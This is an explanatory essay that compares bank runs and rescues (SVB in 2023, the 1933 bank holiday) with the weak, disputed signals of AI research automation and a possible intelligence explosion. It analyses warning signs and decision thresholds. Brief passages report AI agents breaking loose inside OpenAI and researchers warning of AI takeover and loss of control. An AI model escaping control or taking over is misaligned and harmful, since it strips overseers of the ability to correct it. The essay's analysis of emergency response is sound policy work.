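# Crisis Signals in Finance and in AI Research Automation

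## The argument from missing market signals

According to the argument from missing market signals, governments would respond more slowly to an emergency in AI development than to a banking crisis, because AI development has no equivalent of draining deposits or collapsing prices. On 9 March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many customers in the technology industry. The state's banking regulator, the DFPI, reported that figure in its *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), with which it seized the bank the next day. On 12 March the federal authorities guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. By contrast, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI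 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks.

Both numbers are signals, meaning observations that change how likely people think an emergency is. The authorities had a weekend to decide how to respond to the first, but there was no deadline for acting on the second.

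### How a bank with good loans can fail

A bank takes in money that savers can withdraw at any time and lends most of it out for years. Mortgage borrowers need a lender who won't suddenly demand repayment, while savers want ready access to their cash. Because savers don't all need their cash on the same day, the bank can get by with a small reserve. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the Nobel committee's guide for general readers, calls this practice maturity transformation. Silicon Valley Bank did it with bonds, putting a large part of its incoming deposits into long-term securities while interest rates were low, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

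Banks are vulnerable because their loans, as Diamond (2007) observes in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, "cannot be sold quickly at a high price". Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and $10 million of its shareholders' money. It holds $15 million in cash and has lent out $95 million, all of which the borrowers will repay. A buyer who has to decide this week will pay only 80 cents on the dollar for those loans. The bank can cover $15 million of withdrawals from cash, but if depositors ask for $60 million, it has to raise another $45 million by selling about $56 million of loans at a loss of about $11 million. It then has less than $39 million of loans against the $40 million it still owes, so the hurried sale has made it insolvent even though its borrowers would have repaid every loan.

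The break-even point in this example is $55 million of withdrawals. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw less than that can leave their money in the bank, and one who expects them to withdraw more should try to withdraw first. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper) showed that ordinary deposit contracts have more than one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no depositor gains by being the only one to act differently. In one equilibrium, only people who need cash withdraw. The other is a bank run, in which many depositors or lenders withdraw at once because they fear the bank will not be able to pay. A false rumour that the bank cannot pay can start a run, and the run then leaves the bank unable to pay.

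A bank is illiquid if it cannot pay today and insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth. The hypothetical bank becomes illiquid as soon as depositors ask for more than $15 million by closing time, and it becomes insolvent only because of the forced sale. Regulators do not always distinguish between the two terms. The DFPI's order described Silicon Valley Bank as sound before 9 March and insolvent afterwards because it could no longer pay its debts as they came due.

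### What a rescue does

The right rescue depends on which of the two problems the bank has. If it is only illiquid, the central bank can lend it the missing $45 million and take the bank's loans as security. The bank can then pay the depositors in the queue without selling anything, and repay the central bank as its own borrowers repay. A government guarantee removes depositors' reason to join the queue, because the state has promised to pay them. In theory, a guarantee that everyone believes never costs anything. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that it also has a side effect, since a bank whose depositors no longer worry can take bigger risks without setting off a run.

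Suppose instead that the borrowers will repay only $80 million of the $95 million. The bank's assets are then worth $95 million against $100 million of deposits, even without a run, and a central bank loan would only change whom it owes. Someone has to put in capital, which the bank does not have to pay back, or an authority has to close the bank, sell its assets and let the shareholders take the first losses. Actual rescues mix these tools. In March 2023 the Treasury, the Fed and the federal deposit insurer announced a full guarantee for the depositors of two closed banks, but no protection for their shareholders, and new central bank lending for other banks (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023).

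### AI research automation and the intelligence explosion

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human researchers would otherwise do to develop new AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, roughly divides that work in two. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to allocate computing power, while research engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering. AI's share of the work has grown quickly since then. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 white paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level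 supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Automating AI research does not accelerate AI progress by an equal factor. Acceleration here means how fast AI capabilities improve as a multiple of their pace in an earlier reference period. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model of the gap. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also use computing power. If labour and experiments matter about equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. On these assumptions, a large change inside a company could look modest in its products.

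The feedback loop closes when faster research produces AI systems that are better at research. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would bring about an "intelligence explosion"; the term now refers to AI improving AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. According to GovAI's paper, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and developers could run copies of an automated researcher equivalent to millions more. Whether the loop runs away depends on how long each round takes. If the first doubling of capability takes a year and so does every later one, ten doublings take ten years. If each later doubling instead takes a quarter less time than the one before, the tenth takes under a month and all ten take less than four years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that growth can approach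 infinity in finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, however large the improvement in each.

The white paper, as reported in Olson's *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), lists several things that could keep the rounds long, including limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. In the economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, two forces can offset diminishing returns to ideas. Advances in one research field make others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware, partly because better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. Participants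 in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed widely about how likely all this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

An emergency response is government action within days or weeks to halt, slow or contain a danger. Governments have long had such measures for banks, but those for AI are mostly proposals. GovAI's paper proposes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, monitoring of high-stakes experiments with the option of shutting them down, and emergency plans for large cyber or biological incidents and for loss of control over AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists blunter measures that would be possible with the right technical tools, including a sudden intervention on computing power worldwide and a halt to the production of advanced chips. He adds that society could not yet stop the creation of a superintelligence if it wanted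 to.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Financial rescues were fast partly because their signals were immediate and hard to dispute.
2. Evidence of AI research automation lacks these qualities.
3. Market prices do not fill the gap.
4. Purpose-built indicators and visible incidents will not fill it in time.

Conclusion: an AI emergency response would be slower than a financial rescue.

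The premises are rather different kinds of claim, so it helps to know what would count for or against each before examining them in turn below.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, so a list of fast rescues cannot establish it. A better test would be whether governments took longer to respond to financial crises in which the losses were just as real but there was no run. The word "partly" also matters, because any of several other advantages might explain the speed of bank rescues. Rescuers had central banks with money to lend, laws that let them seize a failing firm, and staff who had done it before.

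Premise 2 combines lateness, ambiguity and secrecy, which have different remedies. According to Toner and colleagues, public evidence on automation depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Secrecy may well increase. Field interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A government could in principle fix that by sending in inspectors. Ambiguity is harder to remove. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. According to the assessment, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people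 who had seen it. Toner and colleagues give a reason to expect this ambiguity to last. People who forecast an explosion and people who forecast a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data can leave both groups' forecasts unchanged.

Premise 3 is a response to the objection that investors in AI companies have every reason to find out how the research is going. Under this premise, share prices may move a great deal, but a government couldn't tell from the movement that a danger has arrived. Shareholders in a bank lose money when the bank is in danger, so its share price falls as the danger rises. But faster research may make an AI company worth more, even if it puts other people in danger.

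Premise 4 concerns the substitutes that people might build or find by accident. GovAI's paper proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending and where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. An incident, such as a serious cyberattack by an AI system, might also provide a signal, though an unplanned one. The premise depends heavily on whether such signals would come "in time". Olson reports a scenario from the white paper in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks, and a quarterly report would then be of little use. Toner and colleagues describe a secret acceleration inside companies that has few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside, in which case the first incident might itself be the emergency.

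The conclusion is comparative. It is compatible with governments responding to an AI emergency, and it doesn't establish that they would respond too late, which depends on how fast the danger grows. It also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that nothing else about AI makes up for the missing signals. A government that had decided in advance what to do, or had only a few companies to deal with, might act quickly on evidence much weaker than a queue outside a bank.

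## What makes a warning sign prompt emergency action

A queue outside a bank prompts a government to act because it forms while a rescue is still possible, anyone can go and see it, the whole town soon knows about it, the remedy is money, and the bank may run out of money by closing time. Most warning signs have only some of these properties. We can see what each one contributes by imagining a town below an old earth dam, where an engineer reads a gauge that measures how much water seeps through.

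A sign is *timely* if it appears early enough to act on. Suppose a damaged dam takes two days to collapse. An engineer who reads the gauge once a week has less than a one-in-three chance of taking a reading during those two days, even if the gauge is accurate. The town also needs time to evacuate after the reading.

*Verifiability* means that people who don't trust the source of a warning can check it themselves. The mayor can send a second engineer to read the dam's gauge. If the first engineer reports only that the dam sounds different at night, or keeps the gauge behind a locked door, the mayor has little besides the engineer's reputation by which to judge the warning.

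*Publicity* means common knowledge: everyone knows about the sign, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. If the engineer writes privately to every household, every family learns about the leak, but none knows whether the neighbours got a letter too. A family that would leave if everyone else did may stay rather than leave alone. A siren carries less information than the letter, but everyone who hears it knows that the neighbours can hear it too. Publicity matters even more in a bank run, because in Diamond and Dybvig's model a depositor's best choice depends on what the other depositors do.

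*Interpretability* means the sign shows what is wrong and what to do. Muddy seepage suggests the water is carrying soil out of the dam, so the engineer should lower the reservoir. A reading 20% above last year's could come from erosion, a wet spring or a faulty gauge, and each calls for a different response. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI progress to a racing car that looks the same from the trackside at 150 miles an hour as at 400. A casual reader of headlines may likewise see only steady progress in each month's new models.

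Finally, a sign has *forcing power* if it means that inaction will hurt the decision maker by a known, near date. If the rising river will pour over the top of the dam at noon on Thursday, the mayor has to decide before then. Suppose instead that the engineer finds a one-in-fifty chance of collapse every year. A collapse is then more likely than not within 35 years, but the mayor doesn't have to act in any particular year.

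The gauge reading is a signal whether or not anyone responds to it. It becomes a trigger only if someone has committed in advance to act at a certain level, for instance if the council has resolved to evacuate at 50 litres a minute. The water reaching the top on Thursday is a forcing event even if the council has resolved nothing. Likewise, an estimate that AI has doubled the pace of research is a trigger only if a company or government has promised to act at that level.

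### Smoke in a waiting room

Publicity matters partly because people in groups respond poorly to ambiguous signs. In 1968 the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then fed white smoke into the room through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes. When they sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% reported it. They also ran eight groups of three real participants. One group reported the smoke within four minutes, and only three had reported it by the end, when smoke filled the room. If people in these groups had acted as readily as those who were alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

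The participants who didn't report the smoke told the psychologists they had decided there was no fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' calm as evidence of safety while the others do the same. Another is that nobody wanted to look frightened. A different experiment by the same psychologists suggests that neither fully explains their silence. Participants in separate rooms heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% promptly went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. They couldn't see whether the others were calm, and the others couldn't see them looking frightened, so they may have assumed that someone else would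 go.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were around. This is compatible with each person holding back a little, since only one person in the crowd has to act. A 2011 meta-analysis of 105 studies by Fischer and colleagues also found that groups inhibited people less when the need for help was unambiguous. Evidence about AI research is closer to the smoke than to a street fight, which is obvious to everyone who sees it. An emergency response also usually needs a particular official or ministry to act, so having many onlookers doesn't help much.

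### The debate over fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, because so many alarms are false. People still leave the building when the alarm rings, because it creates common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable. In his view, people who feel unsure about the smoke are largely afraid of looking foolish.

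He offers a test for readers who think a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone else also believed the 50% figure and agreed on the right policy for it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't the real reason for their hesitation.

Yudkowsky expects no development in AI to serve as the alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it so badly, outsiders have little hope of recognising the signs. People can also explain away each achievement. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers could conclude that chess had been easier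 than they thought. So there may be many signs of AGI, but people will be able to dispute them until it exists. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted his essay's conclusion that people can either act despite the uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much.

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires, because people often ignore them. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said that diners who could smell the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for, though Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. When an alarm does empty a building, she suspects that much of the effect comes from other mechanisms. The alarm wakes people who hadn't noticed the fire, an authority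 requires them to leave, or the noise is unbearable.

People set up most of these mechanisms in advance. A dean who writes an evacuation rule in a quiet month doesn't look frightened, and neither would people who agreed on thresholds for AI before they were needed. The alarm is missing for AI partly because nobody has built it yet.

Grace also argues that societies often act on accumulating evidence without any single alarm. In Grace's picture, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second person agrees, and a third gets up to look, with each step making the next less embarrassing. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences was the nearest thing to an alarm about the ozone layer. It supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying ozone and seems to have prompted several national bans, but a smaller group had presumably already been worried enough to investigate.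 Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also started with a few scientists and grew, leading to the Asilomar conference, although others objected to the end.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree more about what happens without an alarm than about alarms themselves. Both think people can be less cautious in a group than alone, and Grace is agnostic about whether AI will produce a decisive event. But Yudkowsky expects roughly the same uncertainty to last until very near the end, so he thinks people should not wait for clarity. Grace expects evidence and discussion to keep raising concern, and she advises people to correct for the social bias while continuing to read the evidence. In a footnote, however, she suspects that the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late.

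The footnote matters more than the main argument for an emergency response. People had years to debate ozone depletion and climate change, and a process that takes years is of little use against a danger that develops in weeks. Grace's examples show that governments can act on disputed evidence, but not that they can do it quickly.

Events in the autumn of 2026 support parts of both accounts. *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. In a passage quoted in *The Alarm Bells Are Ringing* (Angus, 2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. This is very close to the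 behaviour in the smoke experiment. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon, and according to Angus, both Democratic and Republican politicians began to talk about the need for action. This looks more like Grace's gradual escalation.

People who spoke up still risked social disapproval. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, granted that anxiety about AI was rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) described fears of human extinction as pervasive and the real dangers as not yet clear. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, responded to the warnings by urging countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). By then the alarm had plenty of publicity but was hard to interpret,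 since people who accepted that something was wrong could still disagree about what it was and whether the remedy was better defences or a halt.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their forecasts after METR reported in November on the acceleration of AI research. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, but many sceptics remained. Grace was right that people change their views when the evidence changes, though they don't all reach the same conclusion, as Yudkowsky said.

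Some people hope that a harmful but survivable incident, often called a warning shot, will produce agreement. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* attributes the wait for more evidence partly to the large contrast between the harms of current and future AI systems. Even if a cyberattack by today's AI proves that such attacks are a danger, people can still disagree about what it implies for superintelligence. The public also does not always hear of incidents promptly. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and the company said little about it until the end of July. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, leaves open whether more alarming events will come but argues that the world isn't prepared to take full advantage of them.

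### How sure is sure enough

Disputed evidence can still justify action. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra loss from failing to act when the emergency is real. Doing nothing costs *pM* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*. It is therefore better to act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If failing to act is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, and the threshold is 10%. Waiting for 90% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as failing to act. Grace makes a related distinction about fire alarms. People in a smoky room have to judge both how likely a fire is and what probability of fire would justify leaving. Two ministers could agree the probability is 20% and still disagree about whether to halt a training run, because one thinks a needless halt would be very expensive.

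*M* includes only losses that the response would actually prevent. If the response works one time in three, *M* falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. This is a problem for AI if Jack Clark is right that society could not yet stop the creation of a superintelligence. The formula also assumes that the decision can't be postponed. A minister who will get another reading tomorrow might reasonably wait for it even if *p* is a little above the threshold, but waiting three months is much riskier.

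### How long the evidence takes

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for evidence that arrives one reading at a time. The analyst adds up the evidence after each reading and stops when the total crosses a limit, so the number of readings is not fixed in advance. The evidence in a reading is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is in an emergency than in normal times.

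A belief of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Moving from 1% to 90% therefore takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 891, and the natural logarithm of 891 is about 6.8.

Suppose the readings average zero in normal times and *d* in an emergency, and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one in both cases. A reading of *x* then contributes *dx* − *d*²/2 to the evidence for an emergency. During an emergency, this contribution averages *d*²/2, so doubling the shift quadruples the average evidence per reading. The figures below use illustrative values of *d*, not estimates for any real bank or AI company.

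| Shift in each reading (*d*) | Average evidence per reading | Readings to go from 1% to 90% | Readings to go from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 5 |

With *d* = 4, which withdrawals might reach during a severe run, one daily reading is enough. With *d* = 1, it takes about 14 readings, or three and a half years of quarterly reports, and an intelligence explosion could be over by then.

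Acting at 10% belief requires evidence that multiplies the odds by only 11. That is a total of 2.4 in natural logs, or about five readings. Quarterly reports would supply them in 15 months, shortening the wait by more than two years. Monthly reports of the same quality would cut the wait to five months.

A lower threshold for action produces more false alarms. If the beliefs are accurate, nine out of ten alarms at the 10% level will be false. In a hundred situations that each start with a 1% chance of emergency, there would be one real emergency and up to about nine false alarms. Nine false alarms that each cause a loss of 1 are just worth accepting to avoid one loss of 9, as the threshold implies. But this assumes that the ninth false alarm does no more harm than the first. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last time she was fairly unconcerned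 about fire.

The numbers of readings are averages, and individual cases would vary widely. Even with *d* = 4, the first reading raises belief to 90% only about six times in ten. Each figure in the bottom row is also too low by roughly one reading, because the final reading usually carries the total past the limit and the simple division leaves this out. The figures apply only if everyone agrees on *d*. Someone who would expect the same reading with or without an emergency has a *d* of zero, and no number of reports should change their mind.

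The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the readings are independent. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a team that uses the same method every quarter will repeat much of its error. Suppose that *d* = 1 and every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.3. Even an endless series then contributes only about 1.7 on average, enough to raise a belief of 1% to about 5%, so a typical series would never reach the 10% threshold. A second endless series of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would raise the belief to about 22%.

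## Deposit withdrawals in 1933 and March 2023

A withdrawal is an unusual signal because it also contributes to the failure. A false reading on a dam's gauge does not harm the dam, but a depositor who withdraws $1 million because of a false rumour still leaves the bank with $1 million less. Withdrawals are also measured in money, as are the bank's reserves and the central bank's loans, so an official who knows the size of the outflow knows roughly how much help the bank needs today.

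Officials can also use the rate of withdrawals to estimate when a bank will run out of cash. If the hypothetical bank with $15 million in cash loses $5 million an hour, it will run out in three hours. Officials can agree on this estimate even if they disagree about whether the bank's loans are good. The bank may have less time than estimated, because runs tend to speed up.

### The bank holiday of 1933

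In early 1933 people could still exchange dollars for gold, so the American banking system could run short of either cash or gold. On 14 February the governor of Michigan declared a bank holiday, an order closing the state's banks, to prevent the failure of a large Detroit bank. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes how the order backfired by confirming people's fear that banks were unsafe, and depositors in other states hurried to withdraw their cash. Maryland closed its banks eleven days after Michigan, and by 4 March every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals. Cash in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $5.70 billion on 22 February, and then by another $1.55 billion in two weeks.

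Gold was leaving too, partly because many investors expected the president-elect, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar. *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore, 1987) uses daily figures from the archives of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional central bank that faced most of the demand for gold. The bank's gold reserves fell from $965 million on 1 February to $711 million on 1 March, and then to $381 million on 4 March. The law required it to hold gold worth at least 40% of its notes, but by 3 March its reserve ratio had fallen to 24%.

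At the pace of those first days of March, the remaining gold would have lasted less than four more business days. George Harrison, who ran the New York Fed, said the bank might have lost its whole reserve if it had opened on Saturday 4 March and again on Monday.

The weekly figures do not show most of this. The New York Fed held $711 million on Wednesday 1 March and $698 million on Wednesday 8 March, a fall of only $13 million. By 8 March the banks had closed, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington had made five other regional Reserve Banks provide $245 million.

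The people who saw the daily losses did not act together. On 3 March the Chicago Fed refused to provide New York with $100 million against government bonds. According to Wigmore, some Chicago banks had threatened to withdraw their own gold if it did. The next day the Board declined to compel the Chicago Fed to help. The chairman of New York's association of large banks asked the state banking superintendent to request a holiday on his own initiative, to protect the prestige of the banks and the New York Fed, but the superintendent refused. According to Financial History (2023), Herbert Hoover, the outgoing president, would not act without Roosevelt's public endorsement. Nineteen days passed between Michigan's order and a national one. A forcing event prompts a decision maker to act when that person will bear the consequences of delay, and for most of those days it was unclear who that was.

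Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March. On Sunday he proclaimed a national bank holiday, which closed the banks from Monday 6 March, and on Thursday Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act. The Act approved the closure, allowed a government agency to put capital into weak banks, and let the Reserve Banks issue new notes backed by commercial banks' assets instead of gold. Roosevelt also promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Reserve Banks made on emergency loans. In Silber's view, these measures amounted to an unlimited guarantee of deposits in any bank that reopened, and newspapers described them that way. Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on 12 March, and the first banks reopened the next morning.

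Depositors queued to put their money back. By 29 March they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of the cash that had left the banks since 8 February. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index of share prices rose 15.34%. Because the exchange had been shut since 3 March, Silber compared the rise with the standard deviation of changes over eight trading days. The rise was about twice as large, so it was probably not due to chance.

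Wigmore doubts that the guarantee deserves so much credit. Examiners could not have judged thousands of banks in a week, and the formal deposit insurance that followed in 1934 covered only $2,500 per depositor, while accounts above the limit held about two-thirds of deposits. He gives more weight to Roosevelt's ban on private gold dealings, the controls on foreign exchange and the later devaluation. These controls explain why gold withdrawals stopped, since owners could no longer demand gold. Silber's account better explains why savers brought banknotes back within days, well before the devaluation began in April. Whichever measure ended the run, officials could tell within about two weeks that it was over, using the same counts of cash and gold that had shown it starting.

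### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 12 March 2023

On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The bank intended the plan to strengthen it, but many depositors took it as a sign that the bank was in trouble. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency businesses, had announced its own liquidation the same day.

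On Thursday, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. According to the California regulator's order, the bank ended the day about $958 million short of cash. Fed staff worked through the night to find collateral they could lend against. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later told the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) that the bank expected about another $100 billion to leave on Friday. Withdrawals over the two days would have totaled roughly 85% of its deposits, and the bank could not pledge nearly enough collateral in time to borrow that much.

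California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning, and the federal deposit insurer, the FDIC, announced the closure just before noon Eastern time. At 6:15 on Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that they would protect all deposits, whatever their size, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that had lost about a fifth of its deposits on Friday. The guarantee came about 54 hours after the FDIC announced the first closure, and before the banks opened on Monday.

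### Twenty-two runs and two failures

Large depositors withdraw money by wire transfer, so a run appears in payment records. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records from Fedwire, through which American banks send each other large payments between their accounts at the Fed. Because banks also make large payments on ordinary days, they compared each bank with its own past. They took the money a bank received each day minus the money it sent, subtracted the bank's average over the year to February 2023, and divided by the standard deviation over that year. They counted a bank as having a run if the result fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March.

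The calculation excluded payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders from which banks often borrow, because a bank that replaced its lost deposits with loans would otherwise have looked healthy. It also excluded banks that sent fewer than 30 payments a day, whose flows were too erratic to judge, leaving 663 banks. A bank did not count as having a run if it had crossed −5 at any time in the previous year.

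They found runs at 22 banks, although only Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed at the time. Five banks had runs on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, with two having runs on both days. If payments followed a bell curve, a reading below −5 would occur about once in 3.5 million bank-days. In the year before the crisis, such readings occurred on just under 0.2% of bank-days, which across more than 600 banks could be about one bank a day. Nineteen banks in one day was far above normal, but a single reading below −5 would not have proved that a particular bank was in trouble.

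A fairly small number of large depositors caused the runs. The value of payments leaving the affected banks more than tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20%. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals came to $18.6 billion, or $11.6 million each on average. The payment network that households mostly use showed no comparable change. An FDIC staff study published in May 2026 reached a similar conclusion after tracking individual accounts at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, which also failed in spring 2023. Depositors with no more than the insured $250,000 "generally did not run", Banking Dive reports. The largest depositors were more likely to leave than others even after the researchers allowed for differences in insurance, according to American Banker's *FDIC*.

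On Friday much of the money went to banks with more than $250 billion in assets. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system.

The banks that survived avoided the forced sales that can ruin a solvent bank by borrowing, first from the Federal Home Loan Banks and then, if necessary, from the Fed. The median bank with a run lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5%. Three-quarters of these banks ended the week with more cash than they started with. So a run shows that a bank needs money immediately, but it is a poor test of whether the bank is sound. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, find that runs typically end in failure only at banks with poor fundamentals.

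Sunday's guarantee did not stop the runs on Monday. Cipriani and colleagues found that outflows continued throughout the day. Transfers requested over the weekend, before depositors heard the news, probably don't fully explain this, because those payments would have gone out early on Monday. The researchers suggest that some depositors may leave even when they expect the government to protect them, perhaps because they don't want to deal with a failing bank. Alternatively, customers of other banks may have left because the guarantee formally covered only two banks, and they had to guess whether they would get the same treatment. The extreme outflows had stopped by Tuesday.

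Thirty banks' shares fell by more than 20% over the four days, but only nine of those banks had a run. Of the other 13 banks that had runs, nine had smaller falls in their share prices and four had no traded shares. An alarm set at a 20% fall would therefore have given 21 false alarms and missed 13 of the 22 runs. One likely reason is that shareholders lose whenever a bank's future profits shrink, whereas depositors lose only if the bank can't pay. Another is that a run depends on what a few large customers think the others will do, which can differ between banks with similar balance sheets. Share prices may still have helped depositors to coordinate, since 7.6% of publicly traded banks had a run, compared with 1.0% of private ones.

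### Who could see the money leaving

In 1933 anyone walking past a bank could see the queue, but a run by wire is much harder to see. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) describes the 1984 run on Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The lobby stayed calm while staff in the wire room watched one withdrawal order after another come in. Silicon Valley Bank's employees could also watch withdrawals come in during the 2023 run, and they could see the requests still waiting, which let the bank predict Friday's outflow.

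The Fed runs Fedwire, so it had a record of each payment within the day, but only once a bank had sent it, and the $100 billion of expected withdrawals was not yet in that record. The recorded payments also had to be analysed. Cipriani and colleagues published their count of 22 runs in May 2024, more than a year after the crisis. The analysis could in principle be much faster. Rainone (2021), in *Real-Time Identification and High Frequency Analysis of Deposits Outflows*, tested a method for spotting sudden outflows as they happen, using payments between Italian banks. In the episodes he later identified, banks lost an average of 3% of their deposits over about four weeks, which would give officials time to act on a warning. At Silicon Valley Bank the same method might have given them only a few hours.

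The largest banks could see part of what was happening because they were receiving the money. On Monday they sent about 30% less than usual to the banks with runs, but didn't cut payments to other banks. Cipriani and colleagues think the large banks had probably worked out which banks were in trouble, though the data cannot show what their managers knew.

Other depositors had to rely on share prices, the news and each other. The FDIC announced the failure of Silicon Valley Bank just before noon on Friday. Banks that had runs that day sent about 90% of the value of their outgoing payments after noon, 28 percentage points more than usual. The announcement probably created common knowledge, as the siren does in the dam example. Officials needed to tell people that the bank had closed, but here the common knowledge seems to have made things worse by helping to set off runs at other banks.

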